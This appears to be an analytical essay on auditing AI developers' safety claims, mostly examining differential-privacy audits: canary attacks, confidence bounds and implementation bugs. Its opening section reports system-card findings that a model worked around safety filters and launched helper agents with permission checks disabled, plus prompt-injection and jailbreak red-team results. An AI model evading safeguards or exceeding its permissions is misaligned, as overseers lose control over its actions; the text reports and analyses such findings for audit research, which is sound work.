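# What empirical audits can and cannot establish about AI developers' safety claims

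## Safety claims, privacy guarantees and audits

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, publish claims that a system or practice meets some standard of safety or security. These safety claims appear in system cards, which accompany new models and report how the company tested them. They also appear in risk reports and safety frameworks, where the company argues that the danger is acceptable and commits to certain steps if a model crosses a threshold. An audit is a check of such a claim by a party other than the one who made it, using tests, documents or interviews. Audits of AI developers are new, but researchers have much longer experience auditing differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a published result can reveal about any one person in the data behind it.

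### Three kinds of claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that Fable has safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Read literally, this is a worst-case claim, meaning one that holds for every input, user or dataset in a stated class. A single user who got the model to perform one of those tasks would refute it. Anthropic probably does not mean it so strictly. Elsewhere, the card describes the safeguards as "designed to block" risky exchanges and reports that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). These statements describe an intention and the result of a search, and both could be true even if someone later jailbreaks the model.

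The card also contains a failure-rate claim, meaning a claim that failures occur less often than a stated rate under stated conditions of use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching helper agents with the permission checks switched off. It reports that these cases made up "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is one output of the model. Refuting this claim would take a rate above one in ten thousand, not just one more incident. The figure covers only use inside Anthropic and only the incidents that the monitoring caught, so if the monitors missed half of the incidents, the true rate would be twice the detected one.

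The percentages in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) depend even more on test conditions. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. An earlier model resisted 96.23%. In tests where a user directly tries to override higher-priority instructions, the figure is 99.99%. Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 curated injections on Astra and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Neither this figure nor the 0.21% failure rate implied by OpenAI's indirect injection tests is dishonest, because the attacks and the number of attempts differed. Neither estimates how often injections succeed against ordinary customers.

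OpenAI makes a different kind of claim, a process claim, when it says that it took a particular step. For example, it says that it put in place "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means that staff could not use the model until it had gone through tests of whether it behaves as intended. It also says that it monitors "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, meaning every time the model uses software tools. To check claims like these, an auditor would examine logs and records and interview staff; prompting the model would help little. Process claims can also be sweeping. On a help page for its Fable models, Anthropic states that automated safety checks run "on every user request". That claim would be false if even one request went unchecked, but it could be true even if the checks let many dangerous requests through.

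Some of the most important claims fit none of these descriptions. The numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the September system card, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". This tells readers the direction of the change, but no test result could contradict either word. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these cards at length, similarly complains that readers cannot tell what score would have crossed a biological threshold in the card for the next version of the model. An auditor can usefully judge whether the argument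 for "low" is a good one, but this is closer to peer review than to measurement.

### A guarantee with a number on it

Differential privacy is a useful comparison because it lacks this vagueness. It is a numerical worst-case claim, and large institutions advertise it. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, Apple for learning its users' preferences, Google for models that predict the next word on a keyboard, and Microsoft for a release of synthetic data with the UN's migration agency. Outsiders have also had time to learn how to audit it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) traces research on such audits back to 2013.

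Suppose that a hospital publishes something it computed from patient records, perhaps a table of averages or a trained model, and that Ana may or may not be among the patients. Imagine the hospital doing the computation twice, once with her record and once without. If every possible result is about as likely in one case as in the other, then nobody who sees the result can learn much about whether Ana was there. For this to work the computation must involve chance, since a fixed calculation would simply give two different answers whenever her record made any difference. Write M for the randomised computation, D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one person's data, and S for any set of possible outputs. M satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for all neighbouring D and D′ and all S,

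Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The word "all" makes this a worst-case claim. The inequality has to hold for every possible dataset, including ones built to make a single record stand out, and for every S, and so for every test that an attacker might apply to the output. It also holds against an attacker who already knows everyone else's record, because the two datasets agree on everyone else. Some analysts define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing one record, and others by replacing one record with another. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so the same ε is a stronger guarantee under the second definition.

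The parameter ε bounds the privacy loss, and δ is an allowance for exceeding that bound. The allowance has to be very small, because a program that published the entire database once in every 100,000 runs, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds that Ana is in the data by the ratio of the two probabilities. When δ is zero, the definition caps that ratio at e^ε. With ε = 0.2, the cap is about 1.22, so an attacker who starts at a 50% chance can reach 55% at most. With ε = 8, the cap is about 2,981, and the same attacker could in principle reach 99.97%. An attacker who starts at one chance in a thousand can reach at most roughly 0.12% with ε = 0.2 and 75% with ε = 8.

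These are ceilings, and a real attacker may get nowhere near them. Still, the second ceiling is so high that the guarantee by itself gives Ana little assurance. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop of researchers and practitioners, says that many large deployments ended up with parameters that give "little if any meaningful privacy". A guarantee can therefore be true, and pass any number of audits, while providing little privacy, though stating the parameter at least lets people criticise it.

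### Where the guarantee comes from

The usual way to get such a guarantee in machine learning is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction and size of the change that example would make to the model's weights. It averages the gradients, adjusts the weights, and repeats this many thousands of times. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and change the model noticeably. DP-SGD therefore clips each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit C to length C, so that no example can move the batch's total by more than C. It then adds random noise to the total, scaled to C, to obscure any one example's effect. Clipping is necessary because no fixed amount of noise can hide a contribution of unlimited size. Each step still leaks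 a little information, and a mathematical proof adds up the leakage over the whole run to give the final ε and δ. Choosing batches at random lowers the total, since an observer does not know which steps used Ana's record.

The guarantee comes from a proof, and an audit only tests it. Experiments alone could never establish the guarantee, because nobody can try every pair of datasets and every set of outputs. But the proof covers the algorithm, and the program that implements it may contain mistakes. Annamalai and colleagues give the example of the sparse vector technique, a standard method for answering a long series of queries privately. Researchers who checked its published versions by hand found that most were not differentially private at all. Even code that looks correct can fail because of how computers round the decimals in the noise. With DP-SGD, engineers may be tempted not to clip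 every example separately, because doing so makes poor use of the chips that speed up training. Cummings and colleagues note that engineers can work around this, but the workaround takes extra work and expertise, and presumably creates more chances for mistakes.

An auditor of a privacy guarantee tests the program that implements the algorithm. A common method is to plant a canary, a record made up for the purpose, in some training runs and not in others, then measure how accurately an attack can identify from the output which runs contained it. If the attack does better than ε and δ allow, by more than chance would explain, the guarantee is false for that program, even if it has been proved for the algorithm.

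When a privacy audit finds nothing, the proof still supports the guarantee. No comparable proof supports safety claims about frontier models, such as the statement that Fable's safeguards prevent certain tasks. Tests are a large part of the evidence for these claims, so what the tests can establish matters much more.

### Who does the checking

Most of the tests in a system card are the developer's own evaluations, and Anthropic, for example, says it ran the majority of its tests in-house. This work may be excellent, because the company's engineers know the model best and can examine anything they like. But the company also benefits from good results and decides which results to publish.

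An audit takes the judgement away from the party with that interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with evaluation of a company's systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. A researcher who refutes a claim using only a customer account does not meet this demanding definition, but has still audited the claim in the plain sense of checking it from outside, and privacy researchers would recognise the activity. Many claims cannot be checked with a customer account, however, such as whether OpenAI really held Astra back from its staff until the evaluations were done. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed one section of a February risk report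 from Anthropic, it relied partly on unpublished company material.

Some third parties are more independent of developers than others. OpenAI, for example, published Gray Swan's figures in its own system card. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much their conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

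A government test differs from an audit in the sense used here, which begins with a company's claim. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute works for the state and can examine any issue that concerns the government, whether or not the company has made a claim about it. The two can overlap, because officials can also check a company's claims. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want a profession of private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, partly because they do not want to rely on governments alone for the expertise, capacity and speed the work requires.

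Specialists disagree about what it means when a competent, independent auditor attacks a system and fails. Annamalai and colleagues write that after a failed attempt to refute a differential privacy (DP) guarantee, users "can be assured that the implementation satisfies the DP guarantees" at a chosen level of confidence. Cummings and colleagues warn that an auditor cannot infer from one attack's failure how the system would fare against others. As stated, these claims cannot both be right, because the guarantee covers all attacks. If specialists can disagree about this in a field with an exact definition, published numbers and more than a decade of practice, it is fair to ask what anyone is entitled to believe when an auditor finds nothing wrong with a frontier developer's claims.

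## How an attack refutes a stated privacy guarantee

An auditor who plants a canary must convert her guesses about which models were trained on it into a number she can compare with the claimed ε. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) did this for another team's code in *Debugging Differential Privacy*.

### From guesses to a lower bound

The auditor starts with a dataset D and makes a second one, D′, by adding a record called a canary. She trains many models on each dataset because training involves chance and its results vary. She then needs a rule for guessing which dataset produced a given model. A common rule uses the model's loss on the canary, which measures how badly the model predicts the canary's label. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so she guesses D′ when the loss is below a threshold.

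She trained the models herself, so she can check her guesses. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often she guesses D′ when a model was trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often she guesses D′ when it was trained without it. If she guessed D′ at random 5% of the time, both rates would be 5%.

These two rates are the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy. Let S be the set of all models for which her rule leads her to guess D′. Then TPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] and FPR is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The guarantee covers every set S and every pair of neighbouring datasets, in either order, so it must hold here too:

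TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The right-hand side is the lower bound, the smallest ε compatible with the attack's results. If a developer claims a smaller ε, the auditor has found a pair of datasets and a set of outputs that break the inequality. One such case is enough to refute a worst-case claim. She doesn't need to know why the attack works, and it doesn't matter how she chose the canary. She can also run the same calculation on her "no canary" guesses and keep the larger bound.

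However, the auditor never sees the true rates, only counts from a limited number of models, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that these counts can be badly misleading. If an attack makes a single positive guess in the whole experiment and it happens to be right, the measured FPR is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials might add one false positive and one missed canary, and the bound would drop to zero.

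Auditors therefore calculate a lower confidence limit that the true TPR almost certainly exceeds and an upper confidence limit that the true FPR almost certainly stays below, and put those into the formula. The usual method, Clopper-Pearson, uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any number of trials. Chance can easily make the resulting bound too low, but will only rarely make it too high. The auditor decides how rarely by choosing the confidence level. Annamalai and colleagues mention 95% for less critical applications and 99.999% for more critical ones.

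### Testing a claimed epsilon of 0.21

Tramèr and colleagues tested code from *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022). Standard DP-SGD clips each example's finished gradient, but Stevens and colleagues clip two quantities used to compute it. In a simple layer of a neural network, the gradient is the product of the layer's input and a signal that comes back from the layers above. If the program clips the input to length C₁ and the signal to length C₂, the gradient cannot be longer than C₁ · C₂. Stevens and colleagues used this bound to prove a privacy guarantee. They also reported higher accuracy than the best earlier method on three image benchmarks, with a smaller ε each time.

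One of those benchmarks is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With the settings that gave the best accuracy, 98.9%, the code came with a guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001.

Tramèr and colleagues chose their canary by trial and error. They took 25 images from MNIST's test set, gave each a wrong label, and trained 1,000 models with each image and 1,000 with none. They kept the image that gave the highest lower bound and added a checkerboard pattern to its corner to make it stand out more. They used another 2,000 models to find the best loss threshold, which was 2.64. Then they discarded all of these models and trained new ones. The chosen canary's high bound was probably due partly to luck, and confidence limits computed from the same models would not reflect that.

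For the audit itself they trained 100,000 models on MNIST and 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary. There were 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. Put straight into the formula, these counts give an ε of about 3.34. Tramèr and colleagues wanted the chance of error to be below one in ten billion, and at that level the limits are 4,491 true positives and 274 false positives per 100,000:

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) > 2.79

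If ε were 0.21, as claimed, the attack's true positive rate could be at most about 0.34% at a false positive rate of 0.274%. The attack achieved 4.9%, which implies an ε more than ten times the claimed value.

Showing that a number is wrong takes much less evidence than finding out how wrong it is. Tramèr and colleagues call the number of models they trained "absurd" and remark that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on a single graphics processor. A rough calculation supports this. With 500 models of each kind and the same underlying rates, the expected counts are about 25 true positives and one false positive. The 99% limits would then be around 14 for true positives (lower) and 7 for false positives (upper), giving a lower bound of about 0.65. That is far below 2.79 but still three times the claim.

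### The missing noise

The attack showed that the guarantee was false but not why, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, so it had already divided each image's signal by 4,096 when it clipped it. Because the clipping came after the division, one image could still contribute up to C₁ · C₂ to the batch's gradient. The noise was 4,096 times too small because the program set it as though the clipping came first, which would have limited each image's contribution to C₁ · C₂ / 4,096.

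The theorem published by Stevens and colleagues uses the full C₁ · C₂, so the mistake was in the code. They accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match the theorem. Tramèr and colleagues report that this makes the model significantly less accurate, so some of the method's apparent advantage had come from adding too little noise.

This mistake seems easy to make, since Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private training programs with very similar bugs. They suggest checking that the gradient of a batch of B examples is never longer than B times the most that one example can contribute. The original code fails this check, so its developers could have caught the bug without running an attack.

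### Where the method came from

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, were the first to audit DP-SGD by planting examples in this way. They wanted to know whether DP-SGD leaks less in practice than its proof allows, not to find bugs. If it does leak less, a better proof might justify a smaller ε.

The attacks available at the time were too weak to establish much. Jagielski and colleagues tried a standard attack on a benchmark of clothing images, with clipping but no noise. Training without noise has no finite ε, yet the lower bounds from the attack never exceeded 0.11. Such attacks rely on planted examples with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Their own attack finds the direction in which trained models vary least from one run to the next, and plants examples that push the model in that direction, where even a small shift is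 noticeable. Sometimes they planted k copies of an example. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records (when δ is zero), so they divided the resulting bound by k.

Their lower bounds were about ten times higher than earlier methods could give, and within about a factor of ten of the proven ε. This was consistent with the proof, because a lower bound should fall below the claimed value if the claim is true. Tramèr and colleagues did essentially the same calculation and got a bound above the claimed value.

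Jagielski and colleagues also calculated how the number of models limits the ε an audit can demonstrate. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, even an attack that made no mistakes could not show that ε is above 4.54, because 500 correct guesses in a row are still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. They compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where researchers' attempts to break ciphers help people decide which ones to use, even though no number of failed attempts proves a cipher secure.

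### Refutations on paper

People found the errors in the broken versions of the sparse vector technique by reading the algorithms closely, without running any attack. For each query, the technique adds noise to a threshold and to some quantity in the data, then reports whether the noisy quantity is above the noisy threshold. "Below" answers add no privacy loss, however many there are, but "above" answers do, so the program has to stop after a fixed number, c, of "above" answers.

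In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) compared six versions of the technique and found that two were private. The other four used too little noise, never stopped, or published the noisy quantity itself, and three of these satisfied no finite ε. For the fourth, they could establish only an ε that was (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed one. In its intended application, finding the most frequent combinations of items in a database, c ran from 50 to 400, so the guarantee they could establish was roughly 75 to 600 times weaker than claimed.

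One version fails because it adds noise to the threshold but not to the quantities. Suppose changing one record moves the first quantity from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. On the original data, the answers "below, above" appear whenever the noisy threshold lands between 0 and 1. On the changed data they can never appear, because the threshold would have to be above 1 and no higher than 0. Anyone who sees those answers therefore knows which of the two datasets produced them, which a privacy guarantee with any finite ε rules out.

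Several of the broken versions came with proofs, and Lyu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of what went wrong. A correct proof can cover any number of "below" answers by treating the threshold as shifted slightly one way, or any number of "above" answers by treating it as shifted the other way. Someone who has checked both cases may conclude that a mixture is fine too, but a proof cannot shift the threshold both ways at once.

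Critics can also make mistakes. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) had already argued in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* that a general form of these variants does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, but Lyu and colleagues found an error in the proof. I think this favours attacks, because others can rerun an attack and count the results themselves.

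Others have automated the search for such errors. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a tool that runs simple algorithms many times and tests the outputs statistically. Its test cases included correct and broken versions of the sparse vector technique. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reported bugs in major open-source privacy libraries.

### A guarantee without a number

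In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to protect some of the data it collects from users, even from Apple. It did not publish the value of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked it out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by decompiling the code, tracing it as it ran, and editing its configuration files to see what changed.

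The Mac adds noise to each item, such as an emoji or a newly typed word, before sending it to Apple. Tang and colleagues found an ε of 1 or 2 per item, in line with the research literature. But privacy losses add up, and a device could send several items a day. Across the four uses Apple had announced, the settings allowed a total ε of 16 per day: 10 for links into apps, 4 for new words, and 1 each for emoji and searches. Unused allowance carried over, and there was no lifetime limit. The links feature did not yet seem to work on Macs, so the real maximum there was 6 per day, compared with 14 on iPhones with a slightly earlier configuration. Even at 6 per day, the total reaches 180 after a month, at which point the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

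Apple had said that it used differential privacy but had not published an ε, so Tang and colleagues' figure did not refute any claim. As far as they could tell, Apple did use differential privacy. They confirmed that the noise settings for emoji and new words matched the configuration files, though they could not fully check the algorithms from compiled code. Apple could also weaken the protection without making any statement false. In a test version of the next iPhone software, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss had gone up by at least 29.

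### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A guarantee can also fail when the proof is valid and the program works as its developers intended, if the proof covers a slightly different procedure from the one the program runs. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*. Most calculations of ε for DP-SGD assume that each record enters each batch by an independent coin flip, weighted to give the desired average batch size. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, which is faster, but their developers still report the ε calculated for coin flips.

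Lebeda and colleagues studied a related scheme that draws a random batch of fixed size at every step. For one set of realistic settings, with 10,000 steps and δ at one in a million, selecting each record by coin flip gives an ε of 0.96, while fixed-size batches give 15.26. This is partly because a canary entering a fixed-size batch pushes another record out, so the total can change by twice as much.

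Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) raise a more general problem in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, which real programs then divide by a batch size before they update the model. This division would be harmless if the divisor didn't depend on the data, because further processing of a private output cannot make it less private. But in the original version of DP-SGD the divisor is the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records in the dataset, and some later versions use the number of records actually drawn.

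Adding Ana's record therefore makes the divisor slightly larger and the noise in the result slightly smaller. Nobody could notice this from one number, but each training step produces as many numbers as the model has weights, each with its own noise. An observer who can account for the gradients can therefore measure the spread of the noise very precisely. The leak grows with the size of the model, whereas the standard guarantee does not depend on model size.

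Wang and colleagues fault the assumption that the theorem about the noisy total also covers what the programs release. The theorem itself is correct, and the problem is not a coding error like the one in backpropagation clipping.

Wang and colleagues also audited four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows, but under extreme conditions, with a single training step on datasets of four and five records. Going from four records to five shrinks the noise by 20%, while going from 60,000 to 60,001 shrinks it by less than 0.002%. For datasets the size of MNIST, they rely on calculation, and the guarantee they can derive for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size is still noticeably weaker than the claimed one. But they acknowledge that a weaker derived guarantee shows only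 that a violation is possible, unless the analysis is exact, and theirs is exact only when every record enters every batch.

Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number before dividing by it. The standard guarantee still holds for most dataset sizes, because adding one record leaves the divisor unchanged, but it fails for the few sizes where the extra record raises the divisor. For example, if each record has a 0.5% chance of entering a batch, going from 59,999 records to 60,000 raises the divisor from 299 to 300, a much larger increase than it would be without rounding.

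Lebeda and colleagues had noticed the issue earlier and called it "only a small detail" when programs choose batches by coin flip. Wang and colleagues show that it can matter more for large models. The expected batch size reveals the number of records. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, that number is the same in both, so this leak disappears. If they differ by adding or removing a record, developers can fix the problem by dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data. DP-SGD looks repairable, but some published values of ε are probably too small for the definition their authors used.

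### Fault and harm

Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) that when a lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, either the analysis or the implementation may be wrong. An auditor can't tell which from the bound alone. The ε of at least 2.79 would have looked the same if Stevens and colleagues had correctly implemented a false theorem. The auditor's own program could also be at fault. If it accidentally planted the canary twice, the true guarantee would allow twice the ε, and a true claim could appear to be refuted. Tramèr and colleagues found the bug because Stevens and colleagues had published their code, and say that their analysis would have been much harder without it.

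The lower bound also doesn't measure how much anyone stands to lose. In the MNIST audit, the attack gave a positive guess for only 2.5% of the models, and those guesses were right about 97% of the time. For all the other models, the guess was right 51% of the time, so an attacker would usually learn almost nothing.

That attacker would also need to know enough about the record to test for it. The record here was a mislabelled image with a checkerboard in the corner, and an ordinary record might be harder to detect. But 2.79 is only a lower bound, and with noise 4,096 times too small, the true ε could be far higher. MNIST is a public collection of handwritten digits, so the bug could not have harmed anyone here. The same bug in a program trained on Ana's hospital records could produce the same lower bound and might reveal that she had been a patient.

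## Why an attack that fails does not confirm the guarantee

Tramèr and colleagues used a canary record to expose a flaw in the backpropagation clipping code, which was adding far too little noise. The flaw would still have been there if the canary had failed to expose it. The guarantee covers every possible record, so, as they point out, failure on this one "would not have confirmed the model's privacy".

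The same goes for any worst-case claim, because failed attacks leave the other cases it covers untested. Testing could confirm such a claim only if it covered few enough cases to check them all, for example if a developer said that a program gives the right answer to each of 500 listed questions. A claim about every possible dataset covers too many cases for that.

### Missing a violation in plain sight

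An auditor can miss a violation even when she has a pair of datasets that could reveal it. Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Auditorium*, describe a library of testers that look for violations using only a program's inputs and outputs. They tried the testers on programs known to be broken, including the four faulty versions of the sparse vector technique, and for each program supplied a pair of datasets on which it was known to fail.

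One of these versions satisfies no finite ε. Kong and colleagues ran three testers on it at two privacy settings and three sample sizes, the largest being 500,000 outputs, and repeated each combination ten times. None of the 180 runs detected the violation. At a claimed ε of 1, one of the testers caught the other three faulty versions every time, but at 0.01 it caught none of them. Kong and colleagues therefore say that failing a test is grounds for rejecting a guarantee, but passing is not enough evidence to accept it.

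The testers' positive results were much more informative. While preparing the experiments, the researchers believed that one of the faulty versions was private at the claimed ε, and were puzzled when a tester kept flagging it. They reread the analysis by Lyu and colleagues and found that the version was not private at that ε. Another positive result led them to a mistake in their own code for computing a private average.

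### How hard it is to verify a guarantee

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, worked out how many runs a tester would need to both reject programs that break the guarantee and accept programs that satisfy it. Their tester chooses databases, runs the program on them without inspecting its code, and collects the randomised outputs. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the program satisfies the guarantee, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the program's true privacy parameters miss the guarantee by more than a margin α. If they miss it by α or less, the tester may give either answer.

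Ordinary audits try to meet only the first requirement, which is very easy. Annamalai and colleagues note that under their basic definition, an algorithm that passes everything counts as a correct audit. The second requirement is harder to meet, and Gilbert and McMillan prove that it takes at least as many samples as breaking a program that violates the guarantee.

The proof turns the tester into an attack. Suppose a tester needs r outputs from each database. For any program that misses the guarantee by more than α, let D and D′ be the neighbouring databases on which it leaks most. An attacker has r outputs that all came from one of these two databases, and she wants to know which. She knows how the program works, so she runs it r times on D and gives both batches to the tester, as if they were one program's outputs on two neighbouring databases. If her original batch came from D, the two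 batches have the same distribution, which is perfect privacy, so the tester will probably accept. If it came from D′, the tester will probably reject. She can therefore infer the database from the verdict and will probably be right.

If r outputs are enough to verify a guarantee, they are also enough to attack any program that clearly violates it. But a program can violate a strong guarantee and still be very hard to attack, and the tester has to detect that program too. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that outsiders cannot verify a strong guarantee from only a few outputs.

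No number of runs can confirm pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, if the auditor knows nothing about the program. For example, a program might print 0 almost every time, but print 1 once in a billion runs with Ana's record in the data and once in 1.2 billion without it. The ratio is 1.2, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0.2. If the second rate were once in a billion billion instead, the ratio would be a billion and the smallest valid ε would be about 20.7. An auditor who runs either program a million times on each database will almost certainly see two million zeros. She could tell the two programs apart with many billions of runs, but the owner could have made the 1 rarer still.

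The parameter δ allows for leaks so rare that few people would worry about them, such as one in a billion runs. With δ above zero, a finite number of runs is enough to test the guarantee, but that number is usually enormous. It grows at least in proportion to 1/α², and α has to be about as small as δ for the test to be informative. Gilbert and McMillan take δ to be about 10⁻⁸, which implies something like 10¹⁶ runs. Tramèr and colleagues could train two small MNIST models a minute on one graphics processor, and at that speed the test would take billions of years. The number of runs also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which for a neural network is the number of possible settings of all its weights.

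### What the owner can offer

The owner can help by describing the program, even if the auditor does not trust the description. In Gilbert and McMillan's most generous case, the owner states the exact probability of every output for every database. The auditor first checks on paper that a program with those probabilities would be private. Then she runs the real program and rejects it if its outputs do not fit the description. This is easier than working out the probabilities from scratch. When δ is above zero, the number of runs needed grows with the square root of the number of possible outputs rather than the number itself, so for a program with a million possible outputs, that factor falls from a million to a thousand.

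A description can even make pure differential privacy testable, provided that no output is very rare. Suppose the owner says that the program prints heads or tails with equal probability whatever the data. If the auditor confirms that both databases give heads between 49% and 51% of the time, the probability of either output can differ between the databases by a factor of at most 51/49, so ε is at most about 0.04. Some descriptions, such as the average output for each database, do not make pure differential privacy testable.

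Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the auditor or the owner has to compromise. The auditor can work without the owner's help if she accepts a weaker guarantee, one that allows failures on unlikely outputs and on unlikely databases. This in effect replaces a worst-case claim with something close to a failure-rate claim. If she wants a stronger guarantee, the owner has to provide information or access.

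These theorems rule out a general-purpose test whose "pass" means that the guarantee holds. But they assume an owner who may be actively hiding something, and most bugs are not so well hidden. An audit with 1,000 models would have exposed the bug in backpropagation clipping, for example. An auditor looking for honest mistakes therefore has a much better chance of finding them than the theorems imply.

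### Violations that a procedure will miss

Audits cannot always disprove a privacy guarantee, either. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove that no procedure can reliably estimate ε for pure differential privacy from a program's outputs alone. The result holds however rough an estimate the auditor will accept, even if she can take as many samples as she likes and decide when to stop as she goes. They say that it also covers attempts only to disprove a guarantee, which Gilbert and McMillan's theorem did not.

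Consider any auditing procedure that is sure to stop eventually and rarely fails a private program. If it audits a program that always prints 0, it will nearly always pass the program after fewer than some large number N of runs. Now suppose the program is changed to print 1 with a probability far below 1/N when Ana is in the data, and a million times less often when she is not. The smallest valid ε is now about 13.8, but the procedure will almost certainly get only zeros and pass the program again.

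An auditor who kept testing forever would eventually catch this program, but she would never know when she had tested a sound program enough to pass it. A successful attack still proves a violation, but some violations would only show up under attacks she does not have time to run.

Gorla and colleagues also show that estimation becomes possible if the probabilities vary smoothly from one output to the next, which rules out hidden spikes. In an experiment with one common kind of noise, their estimator needed about 400 times fewer samples than the theory required. But the auditor usually has only the provider's word that the probabilities are smooth. If the estimate contradicts the claimed ε, the provider was wrong about either ε or the smoothness. If it agrees, the provider may have been right about both, or the estimate may be wrong because the probabilities are not smooth. Gorla and colleagues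 offer a partial check that can detect some programs that are not smooth but cannot show that a program is smooth.

### Weak attacks and flattering numbers

A lower bound is easy to misread as a measurement of ε. If an audit gives a lower bound of 0.001, then ε is at least 0.001. That is true of practically every program, including one that publishes its training data, so the result is not evidence that ε is near 0.001.

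Kong and colleagues accuse earlier researchers of mistaking a lower bound for a guarantee. They write that some authors described models as private with ε = 10⁻³ although the models "were trained without privacy", and cite the 2020 audit by Jagielski and colleagues. The charge seems unfair to Jagielski and colleagues, who present their figures as lower bounds and treat the low ones from standard attacks as a sign that those attacks are weak. They also say that they do not advocate measuring privacy definitively by experiment, because "it's hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks". If Kong and colleagues did misread them, even specialists who build auditing tools can confuse a lower bound with a guarantee.

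Treating a failed attack as confirmation of safety does more damage when there is no proof of safety. Some methods for protecting training data have no mathematical guarantee, and their developers support them by showing that attacks fail. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) re-examined two such defences, which had reportedly reduced attacks to little better than random guessing, and found that the earlier evaluations had severely underestimated the risk. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested five more defences and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations had suggested.

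Part of the problem was that evaluations averaged results across all records, which can hide severe leaks about a few. Aerni and colleagues invented a deliberately absurd defence, "name and shame", that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a standard evaluation on 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would look excellent. Ordinary training has a milder form of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% identified about 4% of the training images overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image.

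Evaluators had also used attacks that did not suit the defence. One defence replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones but keeps its predicted classes in the same order. It weakens attacks that rely on confidence scores but does not affect attacks that use only the predicted label. Canaries can be unsuitable too. Mislabelled images work well as canaries for ordinary training, but a wrong label makes no difference to a method that learns from images without using their labels.

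Aerni and colleagues also tested DP-SGD with very little noise, at settings where the proven ε can exceed 100 million and so gives no meaningful guarantee. At similar accuracy, it leaked less under their attacks than any of the five defences. This is useful evidence, but only about the attacks they tried, which they do not claim were the best possible.

### What the confidence level refers to

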